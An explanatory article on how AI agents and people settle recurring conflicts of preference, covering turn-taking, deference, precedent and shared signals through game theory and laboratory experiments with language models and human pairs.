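# How AI agents settle conflicts of preference: turn-taking, deference and precedent

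## Conflicts of preference and the conventions that settle them

Two agents have a conflict of preference when both gain by coordinating but each prefers a different way of doing it. Suppose two laboratory teams share a machine that has one morning slot and one afternoon slot, and each team leaves its bookings to an AI agent, a program that acts on its behalf. Both agents want the morning because the results then arrive the same day. If both book it, the system rejects both bookings and the machine stands idle. Each agent would rather take the afternoon than have no slot, so they disagree only about who gets the morning. They will face the same choice again tomorrow.

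People constantly settle conflicts of preference, often without a word, by taking turns, giving way, or doing what they did last time. A newer question is whether AI agents arrive at similar arrangements without instructions, and who loses out when they do.

Agents can fail to coordinate when they have no convention to follow. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) seated five copies of a language model at a simulated round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needed both adjacent forks to eat. When all five acted at the same moment and could not exchange messages, the share of runs that locked up or ran out of time ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that picked legal moves at random got stuck in only 13% of runs. When the experimenters added a paragraph to Gemini's prompt telling even-numbered agents to reach right first and odd-numbered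 agents to reach left first, none of 20 runs failed. The added paragraph was effectively a convention, though people had to supply it. The fork problem is more about breaking a symmetry than about clashing preferences, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

### Games in which the players must match

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for conflicts of preference, called Battle of the Sexes. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of how language models play such games, tells the usual story about a couple. The wife prefers football, the husband prefers ballet, and neither gets anything from an evening apart. In each cell below, the wife's points come first.

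| | Husband: football | Husband: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Wife: football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Wife: ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, says the name "Battle of the Sexes" has dropped out of common use for obvious reasons, and calls the game "mixed-motive coordination" instead. Much of the experimental work still uses the old name.

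One round of this game is called the stage game. A Nash equilibrium of the stage game is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Going to football together is an equilibrium, because the wife's payoff would fall from 10 to 0 if she switched alone, and the husband's from 7 to 0. Going to the ballet together is another, with the payoffs reversed. Spending the evening apart is not, since either could gain by joining the other. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. Each favours one player, and the payoffs give no reason to choose one over the other.

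There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, write *h* for the higher payoff from meeting and *l* for the lower. Each player picks their favourite activity with probability *h*/(*h* + *l*), which here is 10/17, or 59%. This equilibrium treats the players alike, but they meet on only 48% of evenings and average about 4.1 points each, less than the 7 points the less favoured player gets in either of the other two equilibria.

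In the repeated game, the same players play the stage game many times and see what happened in earlier rounds, so they can base each choice on those before it. Akata and colleagues ran ten rounds and listed all the earlier choices and scores in each prompt. Luce and Raiffa guessed in 1957 that after "some preliminary jockeying" the players would settle into alternating between the two good outcomes. With the payoffs above, alternation earns each player an average of 8.5 points a round, and Lau and Mui later proved that it can sustain itself when the same players keep meeting indefinitely.

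### Games in which the players must differ

The booking agents have the opposite task: they must choose different slots. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, built a game of this sort and named it the Battle of the Exes. Two former partners take their coffee break at the same time in a town with two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they run into each other, neither enjoys the break at all. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, give it these payoffs:

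| | Second ex: better shop | Second ex: worse shop |
|---|---|---|
| **First ex: better shop** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **First ex: worse shop** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria are the usual ones, two that each favour one player and one in which both choose at random. The two games differ mainly in how their moves are labelled. Lau and Mui relabel the Battle of the Sexes so that each player chooses between "Tough" (go to my favourite) and "Soft" (go to yours). The couple meet when one plays Tough and the other plays Soft, and stay apart when both play the same move, which is the payoff pattern of the Battle of the Exes. The laboratory agents could face either version. They must choose differently if each submits a slot, but they must match if each submits a timetable for the whole day and the machine runs only when the two timetables agree.

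Snowdrift belongs here too, with a twist. In the story that Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, tell, a snowdrift blocks the road home for two people in a car. Each can shovel or stay in the warm. Getting home is worth more to each than the whole labour of clearing the road, and if both shovel they halve the work. The equilibria in definite choices have one person shovelling and the other sitting. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, use these numbers:

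| | Second player: shovel | Second player: stay |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: shovel** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **First player: stay** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Unlike the exes, these two players can choose the same action and both do well. If both shovel, they earn 3 points each, for a total of 6, the same total as when one shovels and the other sits. But shovelling together is not an equilibrium of the stage game, because either player could stop and collect 5 points instead of 3. Taking turns also averages 3 points each, so with these payoffs it only matches steady shared work.

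### Alternating without taking turns

Turn-taking is a convention that gives each party the better outcome in rotation. The pattern of moves it produces depends on the game. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players go to the same event and switch together between football and the ballet. In the Battle of the Exes and Snowdrift, the players hold opposite roles and swap them.

Alternating between two venues gives neither person a turn if their timing is wrong. A husband and wife who want to meet never do if they start at different venues, and two exes who want to avoid each other meet every day if they start at the same one.

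Language models can alternate in step, with both making the same move each round, instead of taking turns. Lorè and colleagues had four small open models, of seven to nine billion parameters, play ten-round games against copies of themselves. Without messages, both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B alternated perfectly in 583 of 600 Snowdrift pairings, and 88% of those pairs moved in step. Both copies of Granite 3.3 8B did so in 526 of 599, with 80% in step. A pair in step switches between shovelling together and sitting together, and averages 1.5 points each, half of what they would get if both always shovelled. Anyone who counted only how often each agent changed its move would mistake these pairs for excellent turn-takers.

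The same Qwen model also alternated in 591 of 600 pairings of the Harmony game, where one option gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so a player has no reason to switch. This looks much more like a habit of the model than an arrangement between two players. Larger models may behave differently, but a regular pattern alone is not enough to establish a convention.

### What makes a pattern a convention

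The philosopher David Lewis drew that line in 1969, and according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026) the resulting account is still arguably the received view. Lewis took conventions to be solutions to recurring coordination problems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition, a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if, as a matter of common knowledge:

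1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects the others to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone wants all to conform, provided that all but one at most already do;
5. everyone would want the same of some rival regularity, incompatible with the first, if the others followed that one instead.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary. For example, some groups greet by shaking hands and others by bowing, and either greeting would work.

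Clause 4 of Lewis's definition excludes some rules that settle conflicts of preference. Under one such rule for disputed goods, whoever already holds the item fights for it and the other party backs off. The rule can hold because neither party gains by breaking it alone. But it is not a convention on Lewis's definition, because a person who follows it would much rather the other always backed off than followed it too. The economist Robert Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf therefore use broader definitions that in effect drop the clause. Without it, a convention is a regular way of acting in a recurring situation that each party follows because it expects the others to. This notion is more useful here because it includes arrangements under which one side regularly yields.

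Both versions depend on expectation. In *Social rules for agent systems*, Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020) restate Lewis for designers of software agents. They distinguish conventions from habits, which an individual acquires by repetition and keeps up whatever others do. Qwen's flip-flopping in Harmony fits their description of a habit. To conclude that two agents share a convention, we would want some sign that each would act differently if it expected something else of its partner, and a long run of matching moves does not provide that by itself.

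### Four ways to share the morning

Here are six days at the shared machine under four candidate conventions. The morning is worth 10 points, the afternoon 7, and a clash 0.

| Convention | Who gets the morning, days 1 to 6 | Agent A's total | Agent B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | A, B, A, B, A, B | 51 | 51 |
| Deference | A, A, A, A, A, A | 60 | 42 |
| Precedent | clash, B, B, B, B, B | 35 | 50 |
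| Public coin toss | A, B, A, A, B, A | 54 | 48 |

Agents can take turns without following a strict rotation. *MAD Chairs* (2025), which proposes a game for evaluating AI, describes a turn-taking norm based on debts between players. Each match goes to the players whom the others owe most, which reduces or reverses those debts, so all players eventually spend equal time at each rank. The paper contrasts this with a "caste" norm, a form of deference.

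Deference means that one party regularly yields because of role, rank, group or earlier possession. Agent B might give way because team A is the senior team. Farrell, following the political scientist Jack Knight, describes how such a rule can emerge without anyone setting it. The tables above give both sides zero for failure, which assumes that failure hurts them equally. If an idle day spoils team B's samples but only delays team A, B has more to lose by holding out. Both agents know this, so B backs down, and after enough repetitions everybody expects it to. Farrell's human example is the harshly enforced expectation, in the American South before civil rights, that Black people make way for white people on the sidewalk. Those at the bottom comply with such a rule because they expect worse if they refuse, whether or not they consider it legitimate.

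Precedent settles a new conflict the same way an earlier one was settled. In the table, the agents clash on the first day, B happens to get the second morning, and both treat that outcome as settled from then on. Lewis thought conventions commonly start this way, with people reaching a solution by luck, by agreement or because it stands out, and each repetition making it stand out more. From the third day, the record looks the same as deference to B, though the reason differs. Starting again with no history could distinguish the two, because a rule of seniority would favour the same team as before, while a new precedent might favour the other.

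Both agents have to see the same coin toss, in which heads gives A the morning and tails gives it to B. If each tossed its own coin, they would clash constantly, as the randomising couple did. Game theorists call the shared version a correlated equilibrium, and here it gives each agent an expected 8.5 points a day. Hawkins and Goldstone describe a variant in which chance decides each day which of two places has the better coffee cart. If one ex always goes to the first place and the other always goes to the second, they never meet, and over time each gets the better coffee about equally often.

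### Standards for judging a convention

Hawkins and Goldstone measure efficiency by dividing what the players earned together by the most they could have earned. In the table, turn-taking, deference and the coin toss all score 1. Precedent scores 0.83, only because the players clashed on day one, and the loss would shrink over a longer run.

An efficient convention can still give the players unequal totals. Hawkins and Goldstone measure equality by counting how often each player got the better outcome and dividing the smaller count by the larger. Turn-taking scores 1. The coin toss scores 0.5 over these six days, though it would tend towards 1 over many. Deference is efficient but scores 0. The choice of measure makes a large difference here, since dividing the smaller points total by the larger would give deference 42/60, or 0.7.

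Agents with equal totals can still have unequal access over time. If A takes the first three mornings and B the last three, both end on 51 points with nothing wasted, exactly as under turn-taking. But B has waited half the week, and if the machine breaks down on Wednesday night, B gets no mornings at all. Papadopoulos and colleagues object that the usual measures, which are based on totals, cannot distinguish rotation from random or monopolised access. They develop numerical measures from a benchmark of perfect alternation, in which each of *n* agents gets the best outcome exactly once in every *n* consecutive rounds.

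All three standards measure only the players' results. Suppose a third team can use the machine only after A and B have finished. A and B may rotate flawlessly between morning and afternoon while the third team works every night, and no score computed from A's and B's results will reflect this. The third team is a third party, someone who is affected by a convention but had no part in forming it. Markets produce third parties on a larger scale. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* points out that researchers use the same theory of repeated cooperation to explain why some animals share food and why firms that collude can charge higher prices. Two firms that take turns winning contracts might do well on efficiency, equal totals and equal access, all measured between themselves, while their customers pay more than they would have under competition.

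## Theory of turn-taking, deference and precedent

It is usually easy to see why two agents keep following a convention, but harder to explain how they came to share it. The Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7 is small enough to work through by hand. Below, *insist* means play Tough and *yield* means play Soft.

### A single evening

When the couple choose once and both randomise, each insists with probability 10/17 because that leaves the other with no better choice between insisting and yielding. Suppose the husband insists with probability *q*. If the wife insists, she gets 10 when he yields, or 10(1 − *q*) on average. If she yields, she gets 7 when he insists, or 7*q* on average. She will randomise only if these averages are equal, and 10(1 − *q*) = 7*q* gives *q* = 10/17. The same reasoning gives 10/17 for her. They therefore both insist on 35% of evenings and both yield on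 another 17%, which is why they average only 4.1 points.

People rarely randomise deliberately when deciding where to go out. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, instead treats such probabilities as each player's uncertainty about what the other will do. On this reading, if the wife thinks there is a 10/17 chance that her husband will insist, she is indifferent between insisting and yielding. If she thinks the chance is higher, she should yield.

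A more lopsided split lowers both players' average payoff even when the total value of meeting stays the same. Lau and Mui compare two games in which a successful meeting is worth 200 points to the two players combined. If the points divide 120 to 80, each player insists on their preferred option 60% of the time and averages 48 points. If they divide 160 to 40, each insists 80% of the time, so they meet less often and average only 32.

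### Turns that need no enforcement

If the couple play every week and take turns, they need no threats to keep the arrangement going. Every round of the rotation is already an equilibrium of the stage game, so the wife would lose by going to the football on a ballet night even if there were no next week. Bhaskar (1997) points out in *Breaking the Symmetry* that if one of them slips, both can ignore it and carry on with the schedule.

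In some games, the player whose turn it is to yield does have a reason to refuse. Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, discuss two fishermen who choose each day between a good spot and a bad one, and who split the catch if they pick the same spot. If the good spot is worth 10 and the bad spot 7, the fisherman sent to the bad spot has no reason to follow the other, since sharing the good spot would bring him only 5. If the bad spot is worth 1, he gains 4 points today by sharing the good one. Suppose the rotation then collapses and both fish the good spot every day from then on. Tomorrow, when he would have had it to himself, he gets 5 instead of 10, and the same gain of 4 followed by a loss of 5 repeats every two days. Rotation therefore survives only if he values a point tomorrow at more than four-fifths of a point today.

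Let *h* and *l* be the better and worse outcomes, as before, and let *t* be what each player gets when both insist. If *t* is larger than *l*, turn-taking holds only if a point next round is worth more than (*t* − *l*)/(*h* − *t*) of a point now. If *t* is smaller than *l*, any degree of patience is enough. The shared laboratory machine falls in the second case, because a clash leaves both teams with nothing. So does Snowdrift, where the person whose turn it is to shovel gets 1 point for shovelling and 0 for refusing.

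The distinction affects how far ahead an AI agent has to look. Kang (2026) proves in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that agents which learn the other player's strategy from past play, and plan ahead, eventually play close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. Agents that only predict the next move and respond to it get close to an equilibrium of the stage game. Such agents can sustain alternation in the Battle of the Sexes, provided each expects the other to alternate. But a short-sighted agent sent to the very bad fishing spot would go to the good one instead. Kang's proofs assume, among other things, that each agent's initial beliefs give some probability to the strategy the other actually uses.

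But stability does not explain why the couple would choose to alternate. Permanent deference to the husband is just as stable, since the wife still prefers 7 to 0, and so is a rule that gives her one good evening in ten. More generally, the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that leave each of them better off than they could guarantee alone. In *Dynamic coordination in efficient and fair strategies*, Brocas and Carrillo (2021) conclude that theory is therefore of very limited use in repeated games. They also argue that alternating is harder than settling on a single good outcome, because the players have to coordinate their strategies and not just their actions.

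### Deciding who goes first

Two copies of one program, with mirror-image payoffs and nothing to tell them apart, have no reason to favour either for the first turn at its preferred outcome. They can use chance to break the symmetry. In the scheme analysed by Bhaskar and by Lau and Mui, each player randomises until one insists and the other yields. Their histories then differ, so the same rule can assign them different moves. In Lau and Mui's version, each player then copies the other's previous move, which swaps the roles every round.

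How hard the players insist at the start depends on what going first is worth. Suppose each has a discount factor of 0.9, so a point next round is worth 0.9 of a point now. The rotation repeats every two rounds, so its value per round is an average of 10 and 7, with weights of 1 for the first round and 0.9 for the second. The player who goes first gets (10 + 0.9 × 7)/1.9, or 8.58, and the other gets (7 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9, or 8.42.

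Let *p* be the probability that each player insists while they are still randomising, and let *W* be what each expects to average per round before they have settled anything. When their moves fail to fit, they earn nothing and start again a round later, which is worth 0.9*W*. The two possible moves are then worth:

- insist: (1 − *p*) × 8.58 + *p* × 0.9*W*
- yield: *p* × 8.42 + (1 − *p*) × 0.9*W*

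A player who randomises must be indifferent between them, so both expressions equal *W*. Solving the two equations gives *p* ≈ 0.525 and *W* ≈ 7.72.

The players now gain little by going first. In the one-shot game, the two payoffs were 10 and 7, but here going first yields 8.58 and going second yields 8.42. Two players who randomise independently can coordinate at most half the time, and this pair does so 49.9% of the time. On average, they lose one round before the rotation begins.

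Lau and Mui split the gain into two parts. Applying their method to these payoffs suggests that most of the improvement, from 4.1 points to 7.7, comes from no longer having to randomise once the players have succeeded, which adds 3.5 points a round. The gentler behaviour, insisting 52.5% of the time instead of 59%, adds only about 0.1. It contributes more when the outcomes are further apart, and accounts for 28% of the gain if the good turn is worth four times the bad one.

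The same equations can give the value of a precedent that lets whoever wins the first successful round keep the better outcome permanently. Bhaskar calls this the "bourgeois" convention and contrasts it with an "egalitarian" one that evens out the payoffs.

| After the first success | Each insists with probability | Chance of success in each round of randomising | Expected average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
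| Keep randomising | 0.588 | 48% | 4.1 |
| Take turns | 0.525 | 50% | 7.7 |
| First winner keeps the better outcome | 0.821 | 29% | 6.9 |

Under a precedent, the players lose only at the start. They know that the winner will get 10 in every round from then on and the loser 7, so both hold out, and they waste about 2.4 rounds on average instead of one. The loss with long turns is somewhere in between, and Lau and Mui prove that the players do best when each turn lasts a single round. All this assumes that the players foresee which rule will follow. Agents that set a precedent without expecting to would have no special reason to fight over the first round.

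Bhaskar concludes from the comparison that a little conflict can help. If the players liked both outcomes equally, repeating the first success and swapping after it would be equally good, so they would have to coordinate on which to do. If one repeated while the other swapped, they would clash. When their preferences differ, swapping is strictly better in a two-round game, which gives a reason to expect it. In the published version of the argument, *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games*, Bhaskar (2000) concludes that among equilibria in which both players use the same strategy, the efficient ones must be egalitarian.

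The argument weakens over an indefinite horizon. Strict alternation leaves the player who went first slightly ahead, and Bhaskar describes a rule that removes this advantage by tracking the discounted totals and giving the better outcome to whoever is behind. When the discount factor is above one half, infinitely many such rules equalise the payoffs exactly, so the players again have to choose among them. With a factor of 0.9, the expected average payoff would rise only from 7.724 to 7.727. Lau and Mui suspect that people in laboratories seldom use such rules because they add complexity for little gain.

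### Coins, owners and landmarks

The players could skip the randomising if they shared a signal, such as a public coin toss. Robert Aumann introduced the general concept, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a device recommends a move to each player, and no player who knows their own recommendation can gain by disobeying it while the others obey. The coin toss qualifies because the player who has to yield knows that the other will insist, and prefers 7 to 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, players who must establish a rotation without a shared signal each expect 7.7 points a round, about 0.8 less than the 8.5 they would expect with the coin.

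Two agents can use a calendar to coordinate as well as a coin. If A takes the morning on odd days and B on even days, they take turns, with the date as the signal. But they must already agree that odd days go to A, since giving odd days to B would work just as well. Bhaskar makes the same objection to schemes in which identical players exchange arbitrary messages before they move.

Deference often relies on an existing signal, such as who arrived first. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied this with the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals want the same territory. Suppose the territory is worth 10 and losing a fight is worth −20. Two hawks fight and each wins half the time, so they average −5. A hawk takes the whole territory from a dove, and two doves share it. If nothing distinguishes the animals, at equilibrium each plays hawk half the time and averages 2.5.

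Suppose that every animal plays hawk when it holds the territory and dove when it intrudes. No animals fight, and one that is owner and intruder equally often averages 5. An animal that always played hawk would win 10 as owner and lose 5 as intruder, for an average of 2.5. One that always played dove would also average 2.5. Both do worse than an animal that follows the rule, so the rule is stable. The reverse rule, under which the owner leaves as soon as an intruder appears, is stable for the same reason, so ownership matters in this model only as a way to tell the two animals apart.

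The averages are equal only because the animals swap roles often enough. If agent A always reaches the booking system first, an ownership rule gives A every morning. Bhaskar extends the comparison to two rounds of Hawk–Dove, where players risk costly fights, and finds that players who start with no owner still do better to swap roles after their first success than to repeat it, even in cases where swapping makes that first success less likely.

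A reputation for being inflexible can also get others to yield. *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games* (Rasmusen, 2017) considers a small probability that one player can make only one move. Even if that player has other moves, they can pretend not to, and the others will coordinate accordingly. Rasmusen finds that this improves efficiency in some repeated coordination games but reduces it in the Battle of the Sexes.

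The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people without any such rule look for an option that stands out, now known as a focal point. When he asked people where they would meet somebody in New York if they hadn't arranged a place, many named Grand Central Station, although any spot would work if both chose it. Bhaskar recounts an example from the economist Michael Bacharach in which two players who both notice colours try to choose the same option. If one option is red and the other four are green, they can both choose the red one. If there are only two options, one red and one green, colour doesn't help, because neither stands out.

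Neither equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes stands out unless something outside the payoffs, such as seniority or alphabetical order, singles one out. A simple rotation could also stand out as a pattern, and Lau and Mui offer their proof that one-round turns give the highest payoffs as a reason why it might. Focal points are a difficult basis for prediction because the agents have to notice the same thing, and what they will notice can't be predicted from the payoffs.

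### How an accident becomes a precedent

In 1993 the economist Peyton Young described adaptive play, a process in which agents need only a record of what others have done. For example, many laboratories might each have an A team and a B team sharing a machine. When agents from the two teams meet, each looks at a random sample of recent rounds at other laboratories and counts how often the other side insisted. It then makes the move that would do best if its opponent insisted at that rate. Occasionally an agent makes a mistake.

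With payoffs of 10 and 7, the tipping point is 10/17, the same as in the one-shot game. An agent yields if the other side insisted in more than about 59% of the rounds the agent sampled, and otherwise it insists. An agent that samples five rounds therefore yields if the other side insisted in at least three of them.

At first the record is mixed, and the agents clash often. But they see different samples of it, and eventually a few B agents whose samples contain a lot of insistence meet A agents whose samples do not, so B yields and A insists. Those rounds enter the record and later agents sample them, which makes the same outcome more likely, until every sample shows A insisting and B yielding. If the early draws had gone the other way, the B teams would have had the mornings. Models in which one whole group ends up yielding to another build on much the same mechanism.

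Mistakes can undo a precedent. With samples of five, this takes at least three mistakes close together, which is rare if mistakes are rare. The two precedents are equally hard to dislodge here because their payoffs mirror each other, so over a very long time the population would spend about half its time under each, in long spells during which the arrangement looked permanent.

Agents that only count moves cannot keep a rotation going. If the record shows perfect alternation, each side has insisted in half the rounds. That is below the 59% threshold, so with large samples both agents insist and clash. To take turns, an agent has to use the order of past moves, or at least remember the last one. A population of learners can therefore arrive at deference easily but never find turn-taking, only because of how they summarise the past.

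### Unequal and changing stakes

Rotation is an obvious compromise when both players have the same amount to gain. *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games* (Romero and Zhang, 2018) studies games in which one player has more to gain. In one game, the first player earns 20 from their favourite outcome, the second earns 10 from theirs, and whoever yields gets nothing. The players earn the most in total by always choosing the first player's favourite. If they alternate, they have equal opportunities but average 10 and 5. To earn the same, they must give the second player two turns in every three, and then each averages 6.7. The players therefore have to agree on whether to aim for the highest total, equal opportunities or equal earnings, as well as on a schedule. In the experiment, they coordinated in fewer than half of the cases with unequal payoffs.

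Stakes can also change from day to day. Suppose the laboratory machine has only one slot a day, and each day it is worth either 10 points or 2 to a team, with equal chance and independently for each team. Strict rotation ignores this, so the team that gets the slot values it at 6 on average. Giving the slot to the team that values it more yields 10 points unless both value it at 2, which happens a quarter of the time. That averages 8 points, so rotation loses a quarter of the value the teams could have had.

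Each agent knows only its own team's stake. Without communicating, each can try for the slot when that stake is 10 points and stay away otherwise. *Which Way to Cooperate* (Kaplan and Ruffle, 2011) calls this cutoff cooperation. Exactly one agent tries on half of the days, both try on a quarter, and the machine stands idle on the rest. If a clash wastes the slot, the teams average 5 points in total, less than they get by rotating. If a clash instead leaves each team with a third of its stake, as in Kaplan and Ruffle's game, they average 6.7, which is more than rotating gives them.

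How much the stakes vary relative to their size also matters. In Kaplan and Ruffle's own game, each player's value was a whole number from 1 to 5, and the two methods scored nearly the same, with 3 points for alternation and 2.88 for the best cutoff. Most players preferred the cutoff, but when the experimenters added 100 to every value, nearly all those who cooperated took turns. A player who ignores the difference between 101 and 105 loses very little.

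To reach 8 points, the agents would have to reveal their stakes. Suppose the booking system asks both agents for their stakes each morning, gives the slot to the higher claim, and tosses a coin if the claims are equal. If B's agent is honest, A's agent averages 0.5 points on a 2-point day by claiming a 2 and 1.5 points by claiming a 10. B's agent has the same incentive to exaggerate. Both end up claiming a 10 every day, so the coin always decides and the total falls back to 6.

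Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, solve this by treating many decisions together and limiting how often an agent can make each claim. Over 20 days, for instance, each agent would have to claim a 10 on exactly ten days and a 2 on the other ten, because the two values are equally likely. An agent could still lie on any particular day, but a false 10 uses up a claim it will want when its stake really is 10, so it does best to be as truthful as the quota allows.

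The idea already helps with two days, if each agent knows its stakes for both days in advance. Each agent marks one day as important. Counting coin tosses, it gets the slot three times in four on the day it marks and one time in four on the other day. An agent with a 10 on Monday and a 2 on Tuesday expects 8 points over the two days if it marks Monday and 4 if it marks Tuesday, so it has no reason to lie. An agent whose days are equally important marks one at random, so it has to misstate the importance of one of them. Together the teams average 7 points a day, halfway between 6 and 8.

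Longer budgets do better because the agents' luck evens out. With a 20-day budget, an agent has to misstate its stake on about 9% of days, and the daily average is 7.6. With a 200-day budget, the figures are about 3% and 7.9. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the loss disappears as the number of linked decisions grows, without any payments between agents, if the target rule is efficient, meaning that no other rule would raise one agent's expected payoff without lowering another's. An agent that is as truthful as possible also secures close to its target payoff whatever the others do. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel later found in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (2022) that the published definition of "approximately truthful" was too strict, and that the theorem holds under a looser one.

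The budget has to match how often the stakes are actually high. If team B has urgent days more often than the designer assumed, its agent will run out of claims and lose slots it should have won. Someone also has to set the budget and count the claims, and two agents that settle into a convention on their own have no one to do this.

More informal kinds of turn-taking recover some of the same value. Jackson and Sonnenschein cite the economist Preston McAfee, who showed that when agents take turns picking from a set of objects, the outcome approaches full efficiency as the number of objects grows, assuming some symmetry between the agents. Two teams that know their needs in advance could take turns picking days from next month's calendar.

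Agents that learn their needs only on the day can swap turns. Leo (2017), in *Taking turns*, analyses pairs who share a regular chore and sometimes trade turns when the cost to one of them is high. Leo (2015), in *Turn-Taking Mechanisms in the Repeated Volunteer's Dilemma*, calls one form of this obligation takeover. It can do about as well as the best scheme with money payments when every cost within the range is equally likely. In a simple swap, whoever gets out of a turn today owes one later, which discourages false claims of urgency much as a budget does.

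## Laboratory experiments with people

People often fail to settle a conflict of preference when they get only one try. Romero and Zhang cite experiments on the one-shot Battle of the Sexes in which as many as 60% of attempts failed, whereas two people who each chose by tossing a coin would fail half the time. Two people choosing independently would fail 60% of the time if each insisted on their own favourite about 72% of the time, so the failures seem to come from both people insisting.

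People make different first moves when they know they will meet the same partner again. Brocas and Carrillo had university students play a repeated game, and in the first round about half the pairs coordinated, no better than chance. But both players yielded in 34% of pairs, and both insisted in only 11%. Among children aged 9 to 11, both insisted in more than half the pairs. Brocas and Carrillo suggest that yielding first may signal a willingness to share, and over many rounds it lowers a player's total payoff only slightly.

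### How often pairs take turns

Many pairs of adults start taking turns if they play enough rounds together, but the rate varies a lot between experiments. Romero and Zhang report that *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (2014) found a rate above 80%. Other experiments have found much lower rates. Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues (2023), in *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies in a transparent decision game*, seated 19 pairs of adults on either side of a transparent touchscreen and let them work out the payoffs themselves. Cason, Lau and Mui (2011), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, gave 192 students in Hong Kong the problem of the two fishermen, in which the fisherman sent to the bad spot can gain by going to the good one instead.

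| Experiment | Better and worse outcome | Each gets if both insist | Rounds with one partner | Sample | Share taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brocas and Carrillo, students | 5, 3 | 1 | 24 | 35 pairs | 71% with first partner, 77% with second |
| Brocas and Carrillo, teachers | 5, 3 | 1 | 24 | 15 pairs | 25% with first partner, 67% with second |
| Romero and Zhang, equal stakes, first partner | 10, 0 | −1 | 86 or 142 | 36 pairs | about 60% |
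| Moeller and colleagues | 4, 3 | 2 | 200 or more | 19 pairs | 53% |
| Cason and colleagues, mild conflict | 98, 42 | 49 | 10 on average | 232 games | 40% |
| Cason and colleagues, sharp conflict | 120, 20 | 60 | 10 on average | 232 games | 19% |

The payoffs are in each experiment's own units, and the last two rows leave out games that ended within four rounds.

The fishermen had the strongest reason not to yield. A player who expected the partner to insist gave up 7 points by yielding in the mild version and 40 in the sharp one. Players could still have sustained turn-taking in both versions, because there was always a 90% chance of another round. By the formula in the previous section, a point next round only had to be worth more than one-seventh of a point now in the mild version, and more than two-thirds in the sharp one. Yet most pairs never took turns, and the players in those pairs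 insisted in 93% of rounds.

Brocas and Carrillo tested adults and 220 pupils from one private school in Los Angeles. For the pupils, they turned the Battle of the Sexes into a game with a red scale and a green scale, one belonging to each player. Each player placed a ball on one of the scales, and if both chose the same scale, its owner earned 5 points and the other player earned 3. Fewer than 2% of pupils aged 7 to 9 took turns successfully with their first partner, while 69% of those aged 13 to 16 did so with their second partner. Pupils did better if they had first played a simpler coordination game in which both players preferred the same outcome. At every age, most pairs either began alternating within a few rounds or never did.

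When two players alternate perfectly, their moves don't show whether each player is following a rule to always alternate or copying the partner's last move. With their second partner, 140 of the 290 pupils and students had a record that fitted both rules equally well. Another 18 fitted rigid alternation better, and 18 fitted copying better. Only a slip can separate the rules, because a rigid alternator carries on as before while a copier responds to it. Games in which somebody broke the pattern can therefore help show whether two agents respond to each other or just share a habit.

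### When players can see each other move

Hawkins and Goldstone tested whether people coordinate better when they can watch each other choose. They recruited 284 pairs online to play a game called the Battle of the Exes, and their main comparisons cover the 223 pairs in which both players finished and kept paying attention. Each player steered a small triangle towards one of two targets. One target paid 1 cent. The other paid 2 cents in the low-stakes version, which had 60 rounds, and 4 cents in the high-stakes version, which had 50. The computer randomly chose which target was at the top each round. If both players ended up at the same target, neither earned anything.

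Some pairs chose in secret and then could only watch their triangles move. The other pairs could change direction at any time and see each other do so.

| | Efficiency | Equality | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret choice, low stakes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Secret choice, high stakes | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Visible movement, low stakes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Visible movement, high stakes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

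Only clashes lower efficiency in this game, so the efficiency figures imply that visible movement cut clashes from about 30% of rounds to 16%. It also led players to share the better target more equally, but at low stakes the difference could easily be chance. The last column measures how unpredictable each round was, given what had happened before it. A pair would score low if the players rotated perfectly, or if one always went to the top and the other to the bottom.

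Movement works as a signal here because it is also the choice itself. If both players head for the better target, each can see that the other is insisting while there is still time to change course. One of them usually turns away, because the worse target gives a higher payoff than a clash. If they had made the same initial choices in secret, they would have clashed. A player also can't fake insistence without risk, because staying on course leads to a clash if the other player does the same.

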